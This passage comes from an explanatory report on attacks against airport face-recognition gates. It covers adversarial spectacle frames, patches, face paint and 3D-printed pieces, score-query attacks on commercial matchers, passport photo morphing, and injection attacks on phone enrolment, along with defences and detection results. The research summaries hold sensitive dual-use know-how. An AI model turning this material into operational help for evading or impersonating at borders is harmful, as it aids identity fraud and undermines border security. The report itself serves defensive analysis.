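*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers both impersonation and evasion. An impersonator succeeds when their similarity score with the target rises above the threshold, and an evader succeeds when their score with their own enrolled image falls below it. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) combines the two goals in one objective, with one term that pulls the template towards the target and another that pushes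 it away from the wearer.

Both tasks are a little harder at a one-to-many gate than the formulas suggest. An evader has to score below the threshold against every photograph of them in the gallery. An impersonator, like the mask-wearer described earlier, has to score above the threshold against the target and higher than against anyone else in the gallery.

### When the attacker doesn't have the matcher

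*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters and can calculate the gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can send the system many pictures and watch how the scores change. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the pattern on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one, which is called a transfer attack. A gate doesn't show its scores to passengers, so an outsider would almost certainly have to rely on transfer.

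Attacks can transfer between matchers because different matchers organise faces in similar ways. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that two faces with similar templates in one well-trained network usually have similar templates in another, even though the two networks' templates contain quite different numbers. The networks are a bit like two maps of the same city drawn with north pointing in different directions.

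Different matchers don't map faces in exactly the same way, so an attack computed on one can be much weaker against another. In digital tests by Yang and colleagues, a standard flat pattern around the eyes, computed on the open matcher ArcFace, succeeded at impersonation in 95% of pairs on ArcFace, 15% to 26% on three other open matchers, and under 4% on a commercial service. The researchers' own three-dimensional patterns lost much less, falling from 97% on ArcFace to between 59% and 71% on the other open matchers and 54% on the commercial service.

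### Why a worn pattern has to be robust

A traveller in front of a gate camera can't edit the image file. An invisible change shifts each pixel by only a few brightness steps, and printing, lighting, lens blur and compression can easily alter the picture by more than that. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) set pixel-level methods aside in *Adversarial Camouflage* because someone photographed in public can't control how the picture is taken or processed. Invisible changes matter more where the attacker supplies the file, as with a digitally submitted passport photo or an injected video.

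A worn pattern therefore has to be visible, and it has to work in conditions that the attacker can't choose. The slopes for a frontal face in soft light are not those for a face turned ten degrees under a ceiling lamp. The usual answer is to optimise the average result over many simulated conditions:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\text{similarity}\big(f(t(x,p)),f(r_{\text{target}})\big)\Big]$$

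Here $p$ is the pattern, $x$ is the wearer's face, and $t$ is a random combination of pose, distance, lighting and camera effects from a range $T$. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A pattern that scores 0.9 in one pose and 0.2 in nine others averages 0.27 and fails in nine of the ten poses. A pattern that scores 0.55 in all ten has a higher average and works every time. The attacker accepts a lower best score in exchange for reliability, and often has to make the pattern larger or bolder to compensate.

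The simulation also has to include the camera. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reports that early patterns designed without a model of the camera's processing lost much of their effect in real pictures.

### From spectacle frames to printed faces

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) confined the computed changes to a pair of spectacle frames, limited the colours to ones a printer can reproduce, and smoothed the transitions between neighbouring pixels. Claudel and colleagues give the best results as 97% for evasion and 75% for impersonation. But their comparison of impersonation methods lists the spectacle attack at 9.1%, so the early figures are a poor guide to how well such frames would work against other matchers. A 2019 follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, produced frames that were more robust and less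 conspicuous. It used a second network that had learned from pictures of real spectacles what frames normally look like.

*AdvHat* (2019) moved the pattern to a sticker on a hat, which offers more area. The attack targeted ArcFace, then the best public matcher, and *AdvHat* reports that it also transferred to other models. However, Yang and colleagues count only three physical tests in that work, none of them on a commercial system.

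After the COVID-19 pandemic made face coverings common, researchers began printing adversarial patterns on them. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a fabric mask with one pattern for all wearers that lowered ArcFace's average similarity score by 0.554. That is a very large drop, but the mask would be of little use at a gate where staff ask passengers to uncover their faces.

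Attackers can also use light to create a pattern. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used infrared light, which many cameras detect but people can't see, on the wearer's face. In the evasion test, a volunteer turned their head in front of a camera for five seconds, and the software didn't find a face in any frame, so the process failed before matching began. At a boarding gate, this would probably look like a camera fault and bring a member of staff over. Later systems project visible patterns, but these systems need dedicated equipment and controlled lighting, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out.

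Yang and colleagues came closest to a complete attack. They computed the shape and colouring of a piece covering part of the face, 3D-printed it and had volunteers wear it, in 50 attacker-victim pairs. Without access to the matchers, they tested two phones and two access-control systems, each with both face recognition and a defence against spoofing. The printed pieces got through in 23 of 50 attempts on one device and in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 on the others, or 39 of 80 in total.

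The optimisation for these pieces started from the shape and colouring of the victim's face. In a digital test on ArcFace, with the pattern computed on another network, the success rate was 86% when the optimisation started from the victim's face and 43% when it started from the attacker's. Some of the success may therefore come from ordinary resemblance, and such a piece is best understood as a partial mask of the victim with computed adjustments.

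An attack's success also depends on how strict the match threshold is. Yang and colleagues submitted photographs of the 50 disguised volunteers to services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent. The average similarity scores were 82, 84 and 75 out of 100, but the researchers did not say which score came from which company. Amazon's default threshold is 80, according to Kim and colleagues, but the company recommends at least 99 for police use. All three averages were well below 99.

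### Newer tests, on faces and on files

Kaznacheev and colleagues tested whether a printed patch on the forehead could help the wearer evade recognition. They computed the patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores, then filmed ten people wearing it for a minute indoors and a minute outdoors. In 63% to 72% of frames, ArcFace scored a stranger's photo from a large collection as more similar to the wearer than the wearer's own reference photos. FaceNet, an older matcher not used to design the patch, did so in 92% to 99% of frames.

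The attack worked better on FaceNet, an unseen matcher, than on the matcher used to design it. The digital tests suggest that this is partly because FaceNet is easy to disturb. Pasting a piece of another person's forehead onto the face, with no computation, defeated FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6% of the time. FaceNet's high failure rate is therefore only partly evidence that the attack transfers between matchers. The researchers did not test any commercial system.

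*Adversarial Camouflage* reports the larger physical test. Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a pattern of stripes or chevrons that anyone could paint on their face to avoid surveillance. They optimised patterns on four open matchers and evaluated them on ten, first digitally and then on real skin. Twenty people posed with no paint, with a random pattern and with each of two optimised patterns, producing 1,120 photographs from five angles and two distances.

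The ten matchers recognised an average of 26% of people when an image generator added the best pattern to photographs of their faces, and 80% when the same pattern was painted on real faces. One matcher, IResNet100, recognised 12% in the simulation and 95% in reality.

| Matcher | No paint | Random pattern | Best optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
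| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 (trained on real faces) | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The random pattern caused about 5% of the matches to fail, so optimisation accounts for roughly 15 percentage points. Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed the best pattern on TransFace, but it did far more damage to the two FaceNet models. They conclude that transformers, a newer type of network that includes TransFace, resist these patterns better than older convolutional networks. However, the most resistant matcher on real faces was IResNet18, a small convolutional network.

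Several participants also said that they couldn't unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID while wearing a pattern. This is the study's only evidence about a commercial system, and it's anecdotal. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that Face ID uses a strict threshold, which is plausible, but without a count of attempts or a comparison with random paint, it's impossible to tell what the computed pattern contributed. The main test may still underestimate evasion at a gate, because all the photographs of each person were taken on the same day in good light, whereas a passport photograph may be nine years old.

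*Ghost Attack*, the source of the screen-replay evidence described earlier, is mainly about an optical overlay based on a Victorian stage illusion, in which a transparent sheet reflects a second face over the first. The researchers tested it on 100 faces and five open matchers. They report that up to 32.75% of frames passed as an impostor, but most of these frames matched someone who was neither the attacker nor the intended target. With a threshold loose enough to accept 5% of strangers, a blurred mixture of two faces can be expected to resemble somebody among 100 people. At a stricter threshold, which accepts 1% of strangers, the matchers accepted between 0% and 7.3% of frames as the intended target.

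Claudel and colleagues trained a network that produces a patch for any attacker and target in one pass, without a new optimisation for each pair. In digital tests, the patches achieved impersonation in 54% of cases on one matcher and 27% on FaceNet. Their strongest evasion results were for tracking pedestrians between cameras, which relies on clothing and build, so those results provide little evidence about face recognition.

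Kim and colleagues achieved the highest success rate at a strict threshold, in a purely digital attack on Amazon's Rekognition service. For each victim, they submitted 100 chosen face images and recorded how similar the service rated each one to the victim's enrolled photograph. Each score helps to locate the victim's template, much as the distance to a known landmark helps to locate a point on a map. The researchers combined the scores to estimate the template and generated a face to fit it. At a threshold of 99, Rekognition accepted 92.8% of the generated faces, compared with 0.33% for an earlier method. On three open matchers, the attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time at thresholds that one stranger in a million would pass. That false-match rate is close to the one in 1.4 million required at a gate with 420 people in its gallery.

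A strict threshold therefore does not guarantee protection against an attacker who can obtain scores. Passengers can't obtain them, though someone with access to the system's internal responses might. The generated faces also don't look like their victims to a human viewer. Kim and colleagues submitted them as files and did not show them to a camera on paper or a screen. They expect an attacker could combine their method with ordinary spoofing, but they did not try it.

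### Is evasion easier than impersonation?

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives the usual argument that, in theory, passing for any random person should require changing the face less than passing for a chosen one.

Kim and colleagues estimate that ArcFace needs a similarity threshold of about 0.54 to accept only one stranger in a million, which corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees between two templates. Suppose a passenger's live face scores 0.75 against their reference photo (41 degrees) and 0 against a stranger's (90 degrees). To evade recognition, the passenger has to turn the template another 16 degrees away from the reference, and many directions will work. To impersonate the stranger, the passenger has to turn it 33 degrees in one particular direction. Raising the threshold to 0.60 makes impersonation harder, because it then takes 37 degrees,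 but makes evasion easier, because it takes only 12.

Comparing rates across studies is hazardous, since the patterns, thresholds and matchers all differ. Three studies allow a comparison within the same experiment or line of work:

| Test | Evasion | Impersonation of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Spectacle frames of 2016, best results (as Claudel and colleagues report them) | 97% | 75% |
| Optical overlay on five matchers, 1% threshold (*Ghost Attack*) | 35–45% of frames | 0–7% of frames |
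| Images optimised only for impersonation, on unseen matchers (Zhou and colleagues) | 2% and 18% | 26% on average |

*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that an impostor's altered picture can match both the victim and the impostor, because the matcher applies its threshold to each comparison separately. In Claudel and colleagues' results on FaceNet, for example, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, but similarity to the attacker only fell from 75% to 69%. Evasion is easier when the attacker optimises for it, but successful impersonation doesn't guarantee it.

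The altered face still resembles its owner. This matters to a booked passenger who wants to pass as another person on the same flight, because the gate would pick whichever of the two scores higher. It makes no difference to a stowaway who isn't in the gallery. An evader still needs papers that will satisfy the staff at the manual check.

Impersonation is easier and evasion harder if a gate examines several frames and opens as soon as one matches. In the *Ghost Attack* tests, one matcher accepted 7% of all frames as the target, but 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one accepted frame. A forehead patch that misleads ArcFace in two-thirds of frames might not hide its wearer from a camera that checks several, because it would have to work in every frame.

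### From the laboratory to the gate

An attacker who prepares a pattern in advance doesn't know exactly which network the gate uses. Public documents may name the supplier, but the supplier can change the model without announcing it. The attacker may also lack the target's reference photo and have to compute the pattern from other pictures of the same person. This is less of a problem for an evader, who probably knows which photo is in their own passport.

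The limited number of attempts is a larger obstacle. Kaznacheev and colleagues used 10,000 to 20,000 score queries to develop their patch. At the ten queries per second that Microsoft's paid service allows by default, 20,000 queries take about 33 minutes, although the researchers present the speed limits of commercial services as a serious constraint. A boarding gate gives a passenger one or perhaps two attempts and returns no score. An attacker can rehearse on other matchers but can't test the pattern on the gate's own matcher without risking discovery.

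Patterned spectacle frames might go unnoticed, but chevrons across the cheeks or a sheet of glass in front of the face would not. Researchers often describe their designs as natural or inconspicuous, but Wei and colleagues find that these claims are largely argued for without measuring how people react. Making a pattern look natural can also weaken it. In Claudel and colleagues' pedestrian tests, an unrestricted patch cut a retrieval score on an unseen model from 72% to 0.4%, while a natural-looking version cut it only to 43%.

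Liveness detection adds a further check, but it works better against some patterns than others. Yang and colleagues show that flat patterns stand out in depth and infrared images. Their own printed pieces instead follow the shape of a face, and pictures of volunteers wearing them passed four commercial anti-spoofing services in 41 to 48 of 50 cases.

None of these studies took place at an airport gate. The closest is Yang and colleagues' test of complete access-control systems, which gives good reason to take worn patterns seriously outside the laboratory. But the object that worked best in their test was also the most like a mask, and a skilled attacker might do just as well with a good mask and no computed pattern. Someone who only wants to avoid a match would often fail with computed paint, and would find it simpler to cover their face.

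### Making the matcher harder to mislead

The most common defence is adversarial training, which includes attacks in the matcher's training data. At each step, the developer looks for the change $\delta$, within some limit $\varepsilon$, that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\text{loss}(\theta,x+\delta)\Big]$$

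If the inner search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as before. The protection is also specific to the changes the developer searched for, and Kilany and Mahfouz write that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. For example, a network trained to withstand faint noise may not have been trained on images of a printed nose. When Zhou and colleagues tried their attack on three adversarially trained matchers, their refinements also increased the success of both evasion and impersonation.

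Input purification tries to clean the image before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. Compression, a simple form of purification, discards fine detail that may contain a faint adversarial pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that their improved attack still outperformed a standard one at every compression level they tested. Purification can also remove detail that the matcher needs. To avoid rejecting too many genuine users, some systems described by Kilany and Mahfouz purify only the images that a detector has flagged. Wei and colleagues note that a filter may also neutralise a worn patch by treating it as noise.

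The detector in such a system is a separate classifier trained to tell altered pictures from normal ones. It can miss altered pictures or flag normal ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine passengers, it would stop about four on a flight of 420. Nearly all of these false alarms would occur on flights with no attacker.

An attacker who knows about purification or detection can plan for it. They can add compression to the pose and lighting changes in $T$, the range of conditions over which they optimise the pattern. With a copy of the detector, they can also add its output to the objective and search for a pattern that defeats both the detector and the face recognition network. Stopping existing patterns is therefore an easier test for a defence than stopping patterns designed to overcome it. Zhou and colleagues did not design their attack to withstand compression or adversarial training,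 so their results probably understate what an adaptive attacker could do.

Another approach is to make the matcher's map of faces less like those of other matchers. Kim and colleagues tested their attack on two matchers whose training methods have this kind of effect. One method spreads templates more evenly, and it reduced the attack's success rate to 41%, compared with 85% to 89% on comparable networks. The other reduced it to 0.13%. However, the attackers used the same substitute network throughout. If they had trained a substitute by the defender's method, the two maps might have been similar again. Kim and colleagues leave the effect of different substitutes to future work.

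A matcher that resists attack can also be less accurate on ordinary images. In the *Ghost Attack* tests, the matcher MagFace accepted no frames as the intended target at the 1% threshold, but it failed to match about 15% of the plain pictures to the right people. An operator judging whether this defence succeeds would need to include the passengers it would turn away.

Worn patterns have to be visible, so staff can remove some of them without software by asking passengers to take off hats, spectacles and face coverings. This takes a few seconds per person and works regardless of how the attacker computed the pattern. It doesn't remove face paint or printed pieces fixed to the skin, which somebody has to notice.

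## Attacks on the reference photo and on enrolment

Neither liveness detection nor the matcher checks that the reference photo shows only the person named in the record. An attacker who has got their own face into that photo can therefore pass through the gate without a disguise, even if liveness detection works perfectly.

### One photograph, two people

The best-studied attack of this kind is the morph. In the usual scheme, an accomplice who is entitled to a passport applies for one with a picture blended from their own face and the attacker's. The official sees a fair likeness of the applicant and accepts the picture. The passport is genuine, including its chip and digital signature, and either person can travel on it. *The Magic Passport* first described the attack in 2014. Blending software is now easy to get and needs little skill. In NIST's guidance for agencies, *Face Analysis Technology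 Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) point out that the software will combine any two faces, although an alert official would probably notice a blend of a man and a woman.

A little geometry shows why one picture can match two people. Suppose the templates $a$ and $b$ of two unrelated people are arrows of length 1 at 90 degrees to each other, so that their similarity is 0. If the morph's template $m$ lies exactly halfway between them, it is 45 degrees from each:

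$$m=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad a\cdot m=b\cdot m=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

If two people's face embeddings have a similarity of $s$, the midpoint between them scores $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$ against each. For a pair with $s=0.3$, that score is 0.81, well above an illustrative threshold of 0.4, so both people match.

These scores are too high, because a live picture never reproduces a stored one perfectly. If the attacker's live face would score 0.75 against an ordinary photograph of them, it should score about 0.75 × 0.71, or 0.53, against the morph. That is still above 0.4, but just below the 0.54 threshold that Kim and colleagues estimated for accepting one stranger in a million. With a morph of two lookalikes, the score would be about 0.60, which would pass. Real morphs don't land exactly on the midpoint, but resemblance still helps in practice. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*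 (2023) reports that matchers accepted more morphs when the researchers paired people by template similarity than when they paired them at random.

### How often real morphs match

*Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) compares morphs from a new generative method with those from seven older methods. The tests used three commercial matchers that rank among the best in NIST's tests, set to accept one stranger in 1,000, a common reference point for passport checks. Of the new morphs, 98.7% matched both contributors on all three matchers, compared with 70% to 96% for the older methods. On a second set, made from synthetic faces, the rate was 64% for the new method and 56% to 74% for the older ones, so the new method's lead depends on the images used.

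A one-to-many boarding gate needs a far stricter threshold than one in 1,000. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, tested 2,175 morphs at a range of thresholds on EdgeFace, a small open matcher. Apila had calibrated the thresholds on synthetic faces, and they turned out much stricter than intended on real ones. This was a problem for the study's main purpose, but it makes the results more relevant to a boarding gate.

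| Similarity threshold | Strangers accepted | Morphs matching at least one contributor | Morphs matching both | Genuine pairs rejected, controlled portraits | Genuine pairs rejected, varied conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.492 | 0.0007% | 99.7% | 73.4% | 0.00% | – |
| 0.567 | 0.0003% | 97.2% | 41.6% | 0.00% | 14.2% |
| 0.597 | 0.0003% | 93.7% | 29.9% | 0.08% | 19.1% |
| 0.640 | 0.0002% | 83.4% | 13.6% | 0.33% | 28.5% |
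| 0.663 | under 0.0002% | 74.8% | 7.6% | 0.66% | 34.5% |

In the first row, the matcher accepted about seven strangers in a million but almost three-quarters of the morphs for both people. A strict threshold does reduce the danger, at a price that depends on the photographs. With controlled portraits it was small. With pictures taken in varied conditions, the strictest setting in the table rejected a third of genuine pairs. Apila expects border checks to fall somewhere between the two. (Apila also reports that only 2.5% of morphs matched both people at a threshold of 0.630. That figure must be a mistake, since 13.6% did so at the stricter 0.640.)

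At a gate that searches a gallery, the attacker travels on the accomplice's booking, so the gallery holds the accomplice's photographs. Some may come from earlier border crossings and show the accomplice's real face. These photographs don't stop the attack, because the gate acts on the best match and the attacker only has to match the morph.

### Why more accurate matchers remain vulnerable

Matchers have so far remained vulnerable to morphs even as they have become more accurate, a pattern *TetraLoss* (2024) calls the "morphing attack paradox". Mei Ngan, who runs NIST's morph evaluation, showed results for five leading developers at a workshop in May 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, their ordinary miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

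A more accurate matcher can be easier to fool with a morph. It gives higher scores to two pictures of the same person, and because a morph contains half of each face, it also scores the morph higher against each contributor. It scores strangers lower, so the operator can lower the threshold without admitting more of them. Suppose an improved matcher raises the attacker's score against an ordinary photograph of themselves from 0.75 to 0.85, and the operator lowers the threshold from 0.54 to 0.45. The attacker's score against a morph of their face and an unrelated person's rises from 0.53 to 0.60, so a morph that narrowly failed now passes comfortably.

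Developers can train a matcher to resist morphs, but early attempts also rejected more genuine pairs. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) reports that one "morph resistant" algorithm matched both contributors for only 4.8% of morphs but failed to match 11.2% of genuine pairs. For an ordinary algorithm, the figures were 39% and 1.2%. On a flight of 420 people, the resistant algorithm would refuse about 47 honest passengers and the ordinary one about five. The trade-off isn't rigid, since another ordinary algorithm did better than the first on both measures, missing fewer than 1% of genuine pairs and matching both contributors for 24% of morphs.

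Ngan also hopes that if developers solve "the twins problem", the morphing problem may disappear too. This is plausible, because moles and scars had almost no effect on the matchers that Zang and colleagues tested, and the attacker and the morphed photo are likely to differ in those details.

### Detecting a morph from one photograph or two

A passport office often has only the submitted picture to examine. Single-image detection looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or impossible detail around the irises and nostrils. These traces vary with the software that made the morph. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs made with software used in their training, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. With unfamiliar software, the share they caught could fall to "well below 40%".

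Printing and scanning also hide the traces of morphing. *Updates on Face Morphing* (Ngan, 2024) describes US passport applicants posting a printed photograph, which the passport office then scans. *Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) tested eight single-image detectors on 5,483 morphs and 204 genuine portraits that had been printed and scanned. The average equal error rate, at which a detector misses morphs and flags genuine portraits equally often, rose from 11% before printing and scanning to 42% after; chance would give 50%. One detector's rate rose from 5% to 78%, which is worse than chance. The printed morphs still fooled four face matchers. The experiment deliberately used detectors trained only on digital images, and training on scans would probably recover part of the lost accuracy.

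Differential detection compares the suspect picture with a trusted one, such as a live photograph from a gate. In the idealised geometry, removing everything in the passport template that points towards the live face would leave a remainder that points towards the accomplice if the passport photo is a morph, and reflects only differences such as ageing and lighting if it is not. Real detectors use versions of this idea. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) blends the live picture into the document picture and measures how the similarity changes. The change should differ depending on whether the document picture shows one person or is already a blend. Another approach, demorphing, tries to reconstruct the hidden second face, and NIST has added a test for it.

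Differential detectors are better at detecting unfamiliar morphs because they rely more on identity than on traces of software. In NIST's 2025 figures, the best of them caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, depending on how the morphs were made. They are less effective with old photographs. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's police directorate said at a workshop covered in Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* that ageing over the life of a ten-year passport makes detection much harder for both algorithms and people.

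### NIST's latest results and its advice

NIST tests morph detectors on pictures their developers have never seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. By November 2022, a differential detector from the German company secunet missed only 9% to 36% at that setting. In May 2026, Ngan said a leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs, which means it would miss about 28%. Most of the improvement on hard morphs therefore came before the end of 2022.

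secunet gives higher figures for a later version of its product in the same evaluation: 82% of manually made morphs at roughly 1% false alarms, and 94% at roughly 4%. These are the vendor's selection from NIST's results, for one category of morph. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, which added another secunet algorithm on 9 January 2026, now ranks detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms per 1,000 honest photographs. That is closer to what a busy gate could tolerate. In 2022, when the researchers allowed secunet's detector only one false alarm per 1,000, it missed every morph.

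False alarms matter so much because morphs are presumably rare. Nobody knows how rare, but suppose one traveller in 100,000 carries one. Among a million travellers, a detector with Ngan's figures would catch about seven of the ten morphs and flag some 10,000 honest people, so officers would question about 1,400 innocent travellers for every morph they found. Ngan suggests running detectors "behind the scenes" first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

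Ngan and Grother leave the morph detector's setting to each agency. A passport office might choose one that produces no more alarms per day than its staff can review. For automated border gates, they suggest that an agency could skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person. They also suggest making the face matcher slightly less strict, to offset the extra refusals the detector causes.

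The second suggestion could defeat its own purpose. In Apila's results, lowering the threshold from 0.640 to 0.567 raised the share of morphs that matched both people from 13.6% to 41.6%. If a detector then caught 72% of those, 11.6% of all morphs would still get through, little better than the 13.6% at the stricter threshold without a detector. This estimate combines two unrelated tests, and the threshold change is larger than "slightly" implies, but an agency should do the same calculation with its own equipment before lowering its threshold.

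After a differential detector raises an alarm, the guidance recommends sending the traveller to a second inspection. Officers look for a scar, mole or ear shape that appears in only one of the pictures, and take a new, high-quality photo. A genuine passport photo should match the new photo better than it matched the one taken quickly at the gate. If the score stays unusually low and the passport is recent, the passport photo is more suspect. Fingerprints, if the passport holds them, are stronger evidence because officials usually collect them in person.

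People can't easily replace the software. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented in May, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs improved their performance by only 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Robertson recommends choosing officers who are naturally good at comparing unfamiliar faces.

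Ngan and Grother consider prevention more effective than any of this, such as having officials take the passport photograph. Norway and Sweden were doing so in 2024, and Germany planned to follow in 2025. Passport offices can also search their own files. When someone renews a passport with a morph, the search tends to return that person's earlier pictures with unusually low match scores. Ngan and colleagues found this promising for renewals but ineffective for first applications. Neither measure removes morphs already in circulation, and a passport issued last year may be valid until 2035.

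### Morphs found at borders

In September 2018, activists announced that they had submitted a German passport application with a blended photo containing the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. Slides from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, describe the action as a protest against the use of passports to control asylum seekers.

In the Slovenian cases, sellers sold Albanian customers genuine Slovenian passports, and Science Norway describes packages that included an itinerary through Vienna and Warsaw. Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry told a conference that the cases seem to have begun in 2020, when authorities caught several passengers from one flight. The passengers had passed through automated passport gates, and an alert Polish border guard caught one of them. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in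 face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) reports that holders of the morphed passports had paid €15,000 to €30,000 and were seeking refugee status in Canada. Slovenian police had reported more than 40 cases by 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*.

Estimates of how many morphed passports have been found are hard to reconcile. Science Norway reports more than 1,000 at European borders. But when the European research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, or about 50 in total at most. A few countries may account for most discoveries, or the survey may have missed the agencies that make them. Most of the cases in the survey were found because someone became suspicious. Since people accept most good morphs,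 the number of undetected ones could be much larger than either figure.

These travellers beat gates that compare a face with a passport photograph. No documented case involves a boarding gate that searches a gallery, but a gallery drawn from passport photographs would have contained the same false picture.

### McAfee's passport photograph

The security company McAfee tried a related attack in 2020. Its researchers used a neural network to produce a passport-style picture that people would take for one person but face-matching software would match to another. In their scenario, someone on a no-fly list travels on an accomplice's passport. A passport official accepts the picture because it looks like the accomplice, but the gate's software matches it to the banned traveller. A morph, by contrast, works by resembling both people.

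McAfee's team set up a physical system to resemble airport passport checks and did not test an airport's own equipment, according to the company's account in HSToday, *How McAfee Researchers Successfully Bypassed Facial Recognition Verification Technology with AI*. Information Age's *Face scanners can be tricked* confirms that nobody had tried the method in the field. It also reports that the early images were blurry mixtures of the two faces and that convincing ones appeared after a few hundred rounds of training.

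The experiment supports the principle, but not McAfee's conclusion that the attacker "would have successfully passed through security". McAfee ran the matcher and could see which pictures worked. A real applicant would have to guess which matcher the airport uses, and in some countries the picture would also have to still work after being printed and scanned. Biometric Update's *McAfee points to a potentially scary problem with facial biometrics* explains that the scenario also assumes the government has a digital picture of the accomplice but none of the banned traveller. If it had one, a search of the live face against photographs of people on the list could expose the traveller.

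### Enrolling by phone

Passengers don't need to enrol to use CBP's gates, because the government already has their pictures. Some airlines and airports run their own face-boarding schemes and let passengers enrol at home. Typically, an app reads the photo on the passport's chip, compares it with a selfie, and stores a reference photo or template for the airport to use.

Enrolment through a phone app moves the most important check to a device that the applicant controls, with no staff present. In the simplest abuse, which Ngan and Grother mention, the applicant holds a printed morph up to the camera. In an injection attack, software on the phone, or software imitating a phone, feeds the app a prepared video as if it were live from the camera. The video may be a recording of the victim, or a deepfake, in which a neural network puts the victim's face on someone else's movements. It has no paper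 edge, screen pixels or mask seam for a liveness detector to find. Kim and colleagues fooled Amazon's matcher with generated faces submitted as files. Lighting and focus don't degrade an injected video either, so results like theirs matter more here than at a staffed gate.

To board, an impostor needs the scheme to store a face that matches their own under someone else's name. A convincing video of the victim isn't enough, because if the scheme stores the victim's face as the reference, the impostor's face won't match it at the airport. The impostor could succeed if the app accepts a photograph of the passport's printed page, which is easier to forge than the chip, or if the injected face is a blend of the two people's faces. A scheme that keeps the signed chip photograph as its reference and discards the selfie prevents much of this.

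Several checks can make injection harder, and each leaves something open:

| Check | What it establishes | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Device integrity | The phone and the app appear genuine and unmodified | Tampering that the check doesn't recognise, or a genuine phone pointed at a fake face |
| Signed capture | Nobody has altered the picture since trusted hardware signed it | A false picture that enters before the signature |
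| Random challenge, such as a head turn or coloured flashes from the screen | The video responds to a request made a moment ago | A deepfake generated fast enough to respond |
| Comparison with the document's chip | The face resembles a picture that the issuing country signed | A morph in a genuine passport, or an injected video of the rightful holder |

The chip comparison also requires the app to have a country's certificate, which it uses to verify the digital signature on the passport's chip. In 2022 figures reproduced in ICAO's slides, ICAO's main list held certificates from 66 issuers and all such lists together covered 104, compared with about 150 countries. A scheme that couldn't verify a passport's signature would have to turn the passenger away or trust the chip without proof.

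Ngan and Grother accept dedicated, secure phone apps as a form of trusted capture if the apps can resist and detect both injection and presentation attacks, but rate them below a photograph taken in front of an official. When a remote check looks suspicious, they suggest sending the applicant to enrol in person, which means some honest applicants will make an unnecessary trip.

### One success, many flights

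An attacker needs to enrol falsely only once, while a mask has to work on every journey. The attacker can also keep trying at home. With the same hypothetical 3% chance per independent attempt as in the earlier mask example, the chance of at least one success is about 6% in two attempts at a staffed gate and about 60% in thirty attempts on an app that doesn't limit them.

An app can prevent this by limiting attempts per passport and per device, and by sending repeated failures to a person.

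If several airports share a false enrolment, it works at all of them. It lasts until the record expires or somebody compares it with an independent source, such as the passport chip or an earlier border photograph. Deleting references soon after each flight limits the damage only if passengers must pass a proper check to enrol again.

### Tests of injection detection

Standards for testing the detection of injection attacks are newer than those for attacks in front of the camera. The European standards body CEN published a specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024, and work began on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456.

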